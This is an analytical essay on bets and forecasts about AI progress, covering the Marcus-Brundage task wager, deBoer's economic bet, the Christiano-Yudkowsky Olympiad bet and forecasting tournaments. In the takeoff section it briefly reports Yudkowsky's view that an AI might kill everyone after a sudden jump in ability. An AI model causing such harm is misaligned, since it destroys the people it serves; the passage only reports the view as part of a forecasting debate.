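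Some tasks are more likely to be achieved than others, which can make a high threshold easier to reach than it looks. Suppose AI is certain to do the first six tasks and the mathematics task. Brundage then needs only one of the remaining three, which are books, screenplays and discoveries. If each has a 30% chance, he has a 66% chance of winning if the three are independent, but only 30% if AI can do either all three or none. Uneven progress therefore helps the person betting on AI in this example. To break even, he needs a chance of about 55% per task in the independent case and 91% in the all-or-none case.

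### What counts as doing a task

Bettors call the rules that decide a wager its *resolution criteria*. *Mantic Monday*, a column on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares them to small print and reports that prediction markets have a slang word for people who predict events correctly but lose on a technicality. The discretion that Marcus and Brundage gave their judges should prevent some of these losses, but it makes the outcome depend more on who the judges are.

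That uncertainty is costly for anyone who stakes a lot to win a little. Suppose the panel has a 10% chance of reaching the wrong verdict, in either direction. Even if Brundage were certain that AI would do eight tasks, he would have only a 90% chance of winning, slightly less than he needs to break even.

The criteria that refer to prizes are the hardest to apply. A Pulitzer jury has to choose among many good books, so a book can be good enough to win and still lose. Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery was important, but the panel is supposed to decide within months. Task 7 mentions both fiction and non-fiction, so it is also unclear whether a brilliant AI novel alone would be enough.

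Other forecasters have made judgements of quality more definite. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, forecast whether AI will write a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. They name the mathematician Daniel Litt as the judge, so the result still depends on taste, but on that of one known person. They also limit spending on computing to $100,000 per paper and rule out detailed mathematical guidance.

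*Hurtling through 2026* instead names works for comparison and sets an easier and a harder standard for each kind of task. For games, the harder standard is either an original text adventure that has at least ten hours of play and that the forecaster considers as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, or a visual novel decidedly better than *Long Live the Queen*. By August 2026, AI had probably met the easier standard but clearly not the harder one, a partial result that a single pass-or-fail threshold would have missed.

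The criteria also have to specify how often AI must succeed. Task 6 requires a model to write bug-free code "reliably", which is far more demanding than doing it once. If a model averages one mistake per 10,000 lines, and the mistakes are independent, only about 37% of its 10,000-line programs will have none. For 90% of them to have none, it can average only about one mistake per 95,000 lines. Tasks 7 to 9 don't mention reliability, so one outstanding book or discovery might be enough, though the plural wording could mean that several are required.

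Ren and Khoja set more precise terms for a system that watches videos of chess games for breaches of the touch-move rule, which requires a player who touches a piece to move it. The system must miss fewer than 1% of obvious breaches, and testers must first have had plenty of opportunity to look for games it gets wrong. Without that second condition, a developer could choose videos that suit the system.

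Marcus and Brundage changed the mathematics task after Litt raised concerns about it with Ernest Davis, who had devised it. A published proof may rely on many earlier results that nobody has yet written in computer-checkable form, so converting one paper could require converting a whole field first. The amended test uses only proofs whose background is already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that need a limited number of pages of extra reading to connect to them. The amendment does not specify the page limit, which is to be announced.

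To pass, an AI must correctly convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. A model with a 95% chance on each paper would pass only 36% of the time if its errors were independent, and it would need about 99.5% per paper to have a 90% chance of passing. The amendment made the individual proofs easier but set a strict standard for reliability. It also doesn't mention retests, and the model with a 95% chance per paper would pass at least one of three different sets about 74% of the time.

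Finally, the wager's terms let the judges comment on how general the successful systems are, but don't specify how many separate systems would be too many. One company's model might write the best books while another's writes the best code and a third's is best at mathematics. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but three specialists would be much weaker evidence than one model that did everything. A stricter wager would require one named model to do all eight tasks.

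### Where the tasks stood in December 2026

Brundage's and Marcus's most recent statements differ widely, though they were made more than half a year apart. In 2025 Brundage expected "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027", according to Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*. Marcus (2026) wrote on 2 September, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero".

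Marcus had also forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor graded this as correct, but thought AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task. In September 2025, a market on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* page gave a 28% chance that some AI would solve more than four that year.

AI has since progressed fastest in mathematics. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reported in November 2026 that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. He added that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the report is right, AI can write very long formal proofs. But one new proof doesn't show that AI can pass task 10, which involves converting 20 existing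 papers without a single failure.

Brundage could also cite the proof for task 9. The judges would then have to decide whether a mathematical proof is a scientific discovery, whether solving an old problem shifts a paradigm, and how much Alpöge contributed. Zvi's *AI #191* reports that in October, 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027. They know the company's models well but have a financial interest in them.

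Programming is probably close too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI often completes very large software projects when the result is easy to check. A non-expert's description of a program rarely comes with a full set of tests, so task 6 is harder than those projects. For legal briefs, Ren and Khoja gave an 85% chance of success by the end of 2027.

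The evidence on new video games is mixed. The best models have near-perfect scores on the game-like puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. But in July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test built on a complex board game, and reported that AI struggled to learn from experience on it. These results are compatible, because an agent could learn the basics of a game and still fail to improve with practice. AI's ability to understand films is harder to judge, because knowing when to laugh requires more than describing the plot correctly.

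Writing is the biggest problem for Brundage. In the same November newsletter, Zvi described AI as "remarkably bad" at it, which fits Mollick's complaints about the overlong paper and the dull website. Obituaries, books and screenplays all depend on good writing, and Brundage would lose the wager if AI failed at all three, however well it did in mathematics. If AI managed the obituaries but not the books or screenplays, it would have to do every other task on the list for Brundage to win, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. Ren and Khoja gave a 70% chance that AI would produce a film script comparable to a big-budget studio film's by early 2028, but that is a lower standard than an Oscar.

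New models may not automatically close this gap. In *AI #197*, Zvi described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in early December, more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. Brundage's chance of winning now looks to be below 50%, far short of the 91% he needs, though another year of progress could change that.

At the start of the bet, in early January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%. That forecast predates nearly two years of new models, so it can't be used as the odds for December 2026. Forecasters on Metaculus also gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to answer questions about novels before 2030, and 90% that it would be able to convert mathematical proofs. People can be almost sure that AI will do some tasks on the list and still doubt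 that it will do eight, especially by an earlier date.

### Betting on the economy instead

In February 2026, Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a wager that the economy would still be normal three years later. In a passage quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, deBoer says he chose economic measures because most of them are objective and widely accepted, whereas people can keep changing what they mean by AGI.

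deBoer set 17 conditions and wins only if all of them hold on 14 February 2029. For example, US unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and real GDP must be between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026. Productivity must not have grown by more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years. These ranges are very wide. A single year of 15% growth, which MacAskill's side needs in order to win its wager against Moll's, wouldn't break the GDP condition, though it would probably break the one on productivity.

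Alexander would win if any one of the 17 conditions failed. If each condition had a 97% chance of holding and they were independent, all 17 would hold, and deBoer would win, only about 60% of the time. If they all held or failed together, deBoer would win 97% of the time.

Prices on Manifold, where people trade with play money, suggest that traders see the conditions as closely linked. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave a 61% chance on 23 February 2026 that all 17 would hold. In April, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* priced the conditions separately:

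| Condition | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| GDP stays within the range | 86% |
| Combined jobs in software, accounting, law, consulting and writing fall by no more than 45% | 85% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Productivity growth stays within the limits | 78% |
| No official occupational category loses half its jobs | 71% |

If these five were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 34%, before counting the other twelve. The whole set can't be more likely than its least likely member, which is at 71%, and the price of 61% is not far below that. The comparison is rough because the prices are about two months apart.

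The least likely condition is also ambiguous, because "category" could mean one of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' 23 major job groups or one of its more than 800 detailed occupations, some of them tiny. If each detailed occupation had a one in a thousand chance of losing half its jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, the chance of this happening to at least one would be about 55%. With the same odds for each major group, it would be about 2%. The definition of "category" could therefore decide the wager even if AI had little effect.

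An economic wager tests whether AI changes how people work and what they earn, which the Marcus and Brundage wager does not measure. An AI could write excellent legal briefs while courts, clients and law firms continued to rely on lawyers. Brundage and deBoer could then both win their wagers. Economic measures also cover work that no one thought to put on a list of tasks, so they depend less on the choice of benchmarks.

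But the economy can stay normal even while AI improves quickly, and it can change for other reasons. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo 2025) describes a wager that US unemployment in 2027 will be lower than 8%. Thomas Kwa commented that he would probably take Grilo's side. To push unemployment that high, he argued, AI would have to replace so many jobs that people couldn't find others even in an AI-driven boom, and robots wouldn't be ready in time to take over physical work. A low unemployment rate would therefore be weak evidence that AI had failed at office work. Conversely, a pandemic or war could violate deBoer's conditions even if AI played no part.

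Better terms can remove some of these unrelated causes. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* measures growth from the economy's previous peak, so a recovery doesn't count as a boom. Without that rule, an economy that shrank by 15% and returned to its old size the next year would count as growing by almost 18%. A wager can also be about the economy itself. Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) both expect AI to develop gradually, but disagree about whether AI companies are spending too much on data centres, which no list of tasks could settle.

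Alexander does not appear to have accepted deBoer's terms. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of a technology programme, reported that he balked. The Manifold market also opened as a hypothetical, in which traders were to imagine that the two had agreed. Alexander could have refused and still believed his own forecasts. Taylor records that in 2025 Alexander expected AI to be able to replace more than half of humans within five years. That forecast runs until 2030, a year after deBoer's wager ends, and concerns what AI will be able to do, not how many people will have lost their jobs by then.

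## Settled wagers and what they showed

The wager between Marcus and Brundage may not be settled until 2028, but several older wagers about AI are over. In one of them, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The bet grew out of a larger argument about whether advanced AI will arrive gradually or suddenly.

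### Gradual or sudden

Christiano expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, or roughly 2.8% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, so on Christiano's view people would have some very strange years in which to prepare for even stranger ones. He reasons that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one that is still worth a great deal. He gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

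In an online exchange with Christiano in September 2021, Yudkowsky argued that an invention with 95% of the necessary ideas may have almost none of the effect of the complete one (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). His examples were the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes, which didn't fly, and chimpanzees, which have most of what makes a human brain but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. He expected ordinary economic growth to continue until an AI killed everyone, partly because he thought regulators would keep weaker systems from changing the economy much.

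Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. AI companies want useful products and will look for every such change, so less potential should remain unused. Yudkowsky thinks a mind can acquire whole groups of skills at once, as humans did when brains shaped by making hand axes and outwitting rivals turned out to be capable of nuclear engineering. If he is right, AI could gain its missing skills together after a long period of uneven ability.

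### Looking for something to bet on

Both men wanted to test their views with predictions about the next few years, but found it surprisingly hard. As Alexander tells it, one expected steady growth and the other expected steady growth until sudden death, so their predictions would match until the end.

Yudkowsky named some events he thought fit Christiano's view better than his own, including $10 trillion spent on training a single model and a doubling of the world economy within four years. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, because the growth might still come until then. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

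Each year at the International Mathematical Olympiad, several hundred school students get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits. Yudkowsky had given at least a 16% chance that AI would have the technical capability by the end of 2025. Christiano invited him to revise that figure and treated it as exactly 16%. They staked credibility instead of money.

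Christiano also wrote that if an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. If no AI won gold, then to be consistent, he would have to lower the 25% only to about 24%, because he already thought a gold medal very unlikely.

Christiano also said the wager couldn't test his claim that progress is smooth, because that claim concerned crowded fields with a lot of money at stake. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a jump there wouldn't contradict it. He had never worked in the field, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Alexander, reporting the wager, admitted that he hadn't followed the argument far enough to see how the wager connected to the rest of it, and suggested a small update towards Yudkowsky if an AI won. After the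 wager was settled, one reader of Christiano's post wrote that they had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

### The score

The table gives each forecast's logarithmic penalty in bits, where lower is better. It also includes two forecasts from the comments under Christiano's post, one reader's 30% and the price on a new Manifold market after another reader had bet it down from 58%.

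| Forecast of a gold medal | Penalty if gold | Penalty if no gold |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 3.64 | 0.12 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 2.64 | 0.25 |
| A reader, 30% | 1.74 | 0.51 |
| Manifold, 40% | 1.32 | 0.74 |

Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit from a gold medal, while Christiano would have gained 0.13 bits if there had been no gold. This difference is fair because both of them expected no gold, so correctly predicting that outcome would have earned neither much credit.

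A wager between two people shows only which of them was closer, and Yudkowsky won this one without forecasting the result well. He thought gold improbable, at 16%, and the early Manifold price scored 1.32 bits better than he did, a larger margin than his over Christiano. The market had only just opened and its first prices were erratic, so its score is weak evidence of its traders' skill.

Christiano at first wrote that, after a gold medal, an observer who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more sensible. Christiano partly agreed and moved the claim to a footnote, because the wager compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people wanted to know whose view of AI was right.

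### From silver to gold

AI first came close to settling the wager in July 2024, when two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, solved four of the six Olympiad problems. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. Christiano had said in advance that he would not update on a silver medal and that Yudkowsky would get no credit for one. Still, the market price was 69% when readers discussed the news in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*.

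When Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, told users of the proof language Lean about the silver-medal result, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether a system could claim a medal if it had taken three days to solve one problem. He pointed out that the students would also have solved far more problems if they had been given three days. He still congratulated the team on a large advance over earlier systems.

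In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, says its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. One copy of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* shows a price of 82% before the contest. The price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, though the reader who reported the jump doubted that the announcement alone met the wager's standard. The market later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

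Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little new capability. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team.

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | Both AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
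| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Failed |

An Olympiad usually has two hard problems. This one had only one problem rated above 25, and it was among the three hardest since 2000. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from a US contest in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. So the five solved problems were no harder than those AI could already solve, and the sixth was too hard to distinguish a slightly better system from a much better one.

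The models' most interesting difficulty was with problem 1, the easiest for people. A person can see that one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller version of the same triangle. Chen's reference solution covers this step in a sentence, but the models used paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributes to their poor spatial intuition.

Epoch AI is persuasive about what changed between May and July 2025, but Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on a different question, with forecasts made in early 2022. If models could already solve medium-hard Olympiad problems in the spring of 2025, they gained that ability even earlier than the medal suggests. The unusual mix of problems wasn't simply good luck either, because gold required full marks on all five easier problems.

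Epoch AI credits the systems with reliability because they had one submission each and produced five proofs without a logical gap. Computers can't automatically verify proofs in ordinary language, so the result is some evidence against the view that AI does well only where a program can mark the answer. However, mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid, and their criteria are much clearer than those for a good essay.

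### The hardest problem

Christiano had also forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests. He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing the test, but thought it better to commit to a rule. Under that rule, problem 6 counted as the hardest unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases, problem 3 counted as the hardest.

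The last exception applied in 2024. Problem 3 counted as the hardest because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was an algebra question about functions. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five of more than 600 human contestants managed, but not problem 3. By Christiano's rule, his 4% event had not happened, though anyone who read that an AI had solved the hardest problem of the year would have assumed it had. A solution that took days would have broken the time limit anyway.

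The wording had a purpose. Christiano expected combinatorics to stay hard for machines the longest, because such problems often need an idea specific to the problem. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* says that AlphaProof solved the hardest problem it solved "in a surprisingly uninteresting way". "Hardest" can mean hardest for people or hardest for a machine, and in 2024 these were different problems.

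In 2025 problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so problem 6 counted as the hardest under the rule, and neither system solved it. The 4% forecast therefore did well, with a penalty of only 0.06 bits. Christiano had also said that he would update less if an AI won gold in only some of the years without solving the hardest problems. This happened, so the change he had promised was smaller than his 40% and 50% figures suggest.

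Daniel Paleka, an Olympiad silver medalist who had served on the jury of a harder contest, objected in 2022 that Christiano's two probabilities were too close together. He noted that the five easiest problems at the 2015 Olympiad all suited mechanical methods, so a dedicated program might have scored 35 points with no hope of solving the combinatorics problem at the end. The 2025 systems also scored 35 and failed on a combinatorics problem, though they were language models rather than the dedicated solver he had in mind.

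### Chess, pictures and exams

The sceptic won the oldest of the well-known AI wagers. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet the computer scientist John McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Other researchers joined McCarthy's side, and the stakes grew to £1,250. In 1978 Levy defeated Chess 4.7, the leading program, by 3½ to 1½. He finally lost in 1989, by 4–0, to Deep Thought, a computer that could only play chess. The researchers were right that a program would beat Levy, but it took 21 years instead of ten.

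Scott Alexander's wager on image generators shows how much the outcome of a bet can depend on who judges it. In June 2022 he bet a reader called Vitor that within three years one would be able to draw at least three of five awkward scenes, such as an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. The program got ten attempts at each. Alexander claimed victory after three months, using Google's Imagen. But Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and readers disputed whether some of the pictures matched their descriptions. He withdrew the claim, then won in 2025 with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o, within the deadline but nearly three years after his first claim.

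In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams, Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett at even odds that no AI would earn A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. Two months later GPT-4 took the same exam, and Caplan gave it an A. One A wasn't enough to lose the bet, but almost six years remained. Caplan graded the exam himself, so a mark that hurt his own side is decent evidence that he graded fairly. The A is better evidence of skill at answering exam questions than of skill at doing economics, which includes finding questions worth asking.

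### Seven milestones

Barnett had been the sceptic himself less than a year earlier. In April 2022, a forum post claimed a better than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied by offering to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven things would happen by the start of 2026:

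- A model scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test.
- A company trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations or $1 billion of computing.
- A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- A model solves more than 80% of the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.
- An AI wins Olympiad gold.
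- A robot reliably loads and empties a dishwasher at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds for 2026. For 2030 they offered to risk $1,000 to win $3,000, so they needed a 25% chance of winning to break even. Tomás B. took the first wager and Nathan Helm-Burger took the second. Barnett and Besiroglu risked $500 on each.

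Readers argued over what the offer showed. Someone who believed the original post's 30% could reasonably refuse a wager that required 75% confidence, even on easier milestones. Helm-Burger had to risk $1,500 for almost eight years to win $500, a return of less than 4% a year, which he could probably have beaten with an index fund. And people who expect a catastrophe have little use for money afterwards. The lack of takers was therefore weak evidence of how many people believed in short timelines, though one reader wondered whether it revealed a gap between what people believed and what they said.

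Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both well before the deadline and without clear evidence that two milestones had been met. GPT-4 averaged about 86% on MMLU, for example, but nobody had shown that it passed 80% on all 57 subjects. Barnett conceded because he thought he would lose and preferred to pay. By one reader's later count, the test-score and Olympiad milestones were all met by the deadline, but the dishwasher and self-driving milestones were not. This pattern is consistent with METR's finding that self-driving improved much more slowly than mathematics or software.

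In a retrospective on the wager, Barnett said he was shocked by his own poor reasoning. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult. When he downloaded it, he judged that about 80% of the problems needed little more than putting numbers into a known method. The previous best score of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, because nobody had tried tuning anything larger. APPS accepted some incorrect programs. He still stood by only one of the seven predictions, the one about the dishwasher.

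Barnett mainly concluded that MATH had been easy, and that language models hadn't turned out to be surprisingly good at mathematics. One reader invited him to bet again, using a test that captured what he had thought MATH measured. Barnett declined, partly because he didn't know of a good one. His complaint about the dataset seems fair, but a losing bettor can always say that the test was too easy. If a sceptic can't name a better test, the claim that AI still lacks the real ability is hard to check.

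He made separate forecasts for two milestones that people often treat as one. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median date for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. That was still more than two decades away because he expected regulation, war or other obstacles to cause delays.

### Why the record leans one way

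In the four recent wagers, AI did the narrow tasks, or looked likely to do them, sooner than the sceptical side expected. Only Levy's wager went the other way. The list gives much weaker support than it seems to for the conclusion that people who bet on fast progress usually win.

Settled wagers can overstate the optimists' success, partly because of when wagers end. Someone who bets that AI will do a task by 2030 can win in any year before then, but the sceptic normally has to wait until 2030. If optimists eventually win half of 100 such wagers made at the start of 2022, and their wins are spread evenly over the eight years, about 25 wagers will have been settled after four years, all in the optimists' favour. Early concessions add to the effect, because a sceptic may concede on seeing a milestone approach, while an optimist can almost always hope that one more model will reach it in time.

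People choose which wagers to make and which to talk about. Both sides must agree on terms, which is easiest when a test has clear answers. Barnett said that devising good concrete bets about AI timelines was "really damn hard", and that he and Besiroglu had settled on benchmarks mostly because people with different views of AI's future would accept them as neutral. Developers can also train models most easily on tasks with clear answers, so settled wagers provide little evidence about managing people or judging a ten-year plan. Nobody keeps a list of the offers that were never accepted. Winners also have more reason to write about their bets, although Barnett's account of losing his is franker than most winners' accounts.

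The recent results aren't independent either. GPT-4, released in March 2023, helped Barnett in one wager by getting its A from Caplan that month, and hurt him in his wager on the milestones, which he conceded the same month. The 2025 Olympiad medals both settled Christiano's wager and met a milestone on Barnett and Besiroglu's list. Counting these as separate confirmations of fast progress would count the same advances twice.

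AI also often succeeded at a narrow task without gaining the wider ability that people associated with it. Success at chess led to very little progress on other tasks. Olympiad gold did not mean that AI would soon write well, and in November 2026, more than a year after the medals, Zvi still called AI remarkably bad at writing.

Christiano regretted not having a larger portfolio of wagers with Yudkowsky, since the two had spent months looking and found only one. An observer who trusted them equally would need about 4.3 bits of evidence, or five independent results like the Olympiad all favouring the same person, to trust that person 20 times as much as the other.

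## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Surveys can supply far more results than wagers between two people. Organisers have asked hundreds of people long lists of questions about AI, and many of the answers are now known. But a long list provides less evidence than its length suggests, because a single advance in AI often settles many of the questions.

### Comparing forecasters fairly

Forecasters' scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions. Someone who forecasts ten near-certainties will usually get a better Brier score than someone who forecasts ten close calls, even if the second person knows more.

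The forecasts also have to date from the same time. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster now at METR, recalls on her blog Planned Obsolescence that on 13 December 2024 she entered a survey about AI progress in 2025. About a week later, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual score before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Someone who answered a week later could therefore score better without being more skilled.

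A score also needs a baseline. The State of AI Report (2026), published annually by investors, grades its own predictions and counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among 59 from 2018 to 2024. Comparing this 53% hit rate to coin-flipping is misleading because, as the report notes, most of the predictions concerned unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, so someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would have done well. Two common baselines are "no change" and an extension of the current trend, and forecasters who can't beat these have added nothing useful.

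The 2025 survey also tested calibration, by letting participants give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained it, very close to the ideal 80%, but only 58% did for AI companies' revenue. The benchmark result is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on only five outcomes. For one benchmark, Epoch AI checked 149 ranges against the same number, and if that number had been much higher, most of them would have missed.

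### Ten questions can be worth fewer than two

Suppose luck adds an error with variance σ² to a forecaster's score on each question, and the errors on any two questions correlate at *r*. The variance of the average error over *n* questions is then

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

For *m* independent questions, it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of questions*:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

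| Correlation between errors | Value of 10 questions | Value of 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If the correlation between forecasting questions is 0.5, no number of them can give more evidence of skill than two independent questions. Suppose forecasters flip a coin to predict whether AI will beat expectations. If ten benchmarks always move together and each forecaster uses one flip for all ten, half of the forecasters will be right about every benchmark. If the benchmarks are independent and the forecasters flip a new coin for each, only one in 1,024 will. A perfect record on ten benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence of skill when AI progress is more even.

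The *r* in this formula is the correlation between a forecaster's errors on different benchmarks, not Epoch AI's figure of 0.73, which measures how similarly two benchmarks rank AI models. Forecasters don't know how fast AI in general will improve, and misjudging that pace affects their forecasts for every benchmark at once. If they knew it, their remaining errors would come from the peculiarities of each benchmark and might be nearly independent.

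The formula also applies to people. If 250 experts make errors that correlate at 0.5, their average is about as accurate as that of two independent experts, because averaging cancels out individual mistakes but leaves the shared ones. FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds AI forecasters, tracks when well-known commentators expect AGI, and found that everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They may have been right to, since good evidence should move everyone, but we would also expect such agreement if they were all reacting to the same news.

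### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in the relevant fields and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that later occurred, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

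| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The experts' total logarithmic score was about 6 bits better, which would justify trusting them 64 times as much as the superforecasters if the questions were independent. But if the correlation between questions is 0.5, the four provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones. A rough adjustment for this cuts the experts' lead to about 2.4 bits, which would justify trusting them about five times as much.

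Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The participants weren't simply pessimistic about technology, since both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

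On average, individual participants did not beat forecasts that assumed no change or extrapolated past trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. These baselines had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so a good short-term record gave little guidance about whose long-term views to trust.

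### The expert panel since 2025

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words to explain their forecasts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

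In one survey round in November and December 2025, experts forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems. Their median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute says this guarantees that the final answer to the forecasting question will be at least 33%.

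That looks like five years of expected progress in a few weeks, but a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The leading models had each solved one and GPT-5.2 solved five, while the experts' 14% amounts to about two. A model that solves 20% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. The experts were too cautious, but 15 problems are too few to tell by how much.

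The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey about METR's time horizons, conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest task that any model could complete with 80% reliability was 1.5 hours long. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The forecasts are for the longest horizon of any model, so the year-end figure can't be lower than that.

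The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that METR's 50% horizon doubled at that rate until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. A four-month doubling time would have taken the 80% horizon to more than six hours by December, so simply extending the recent trend would probably have given a better forecast.

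The experts also expected AI to take until 2030 to reach eight hours, while superforecasters expected it in 2028. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only about 1.2 doublings, so the experts must have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026.

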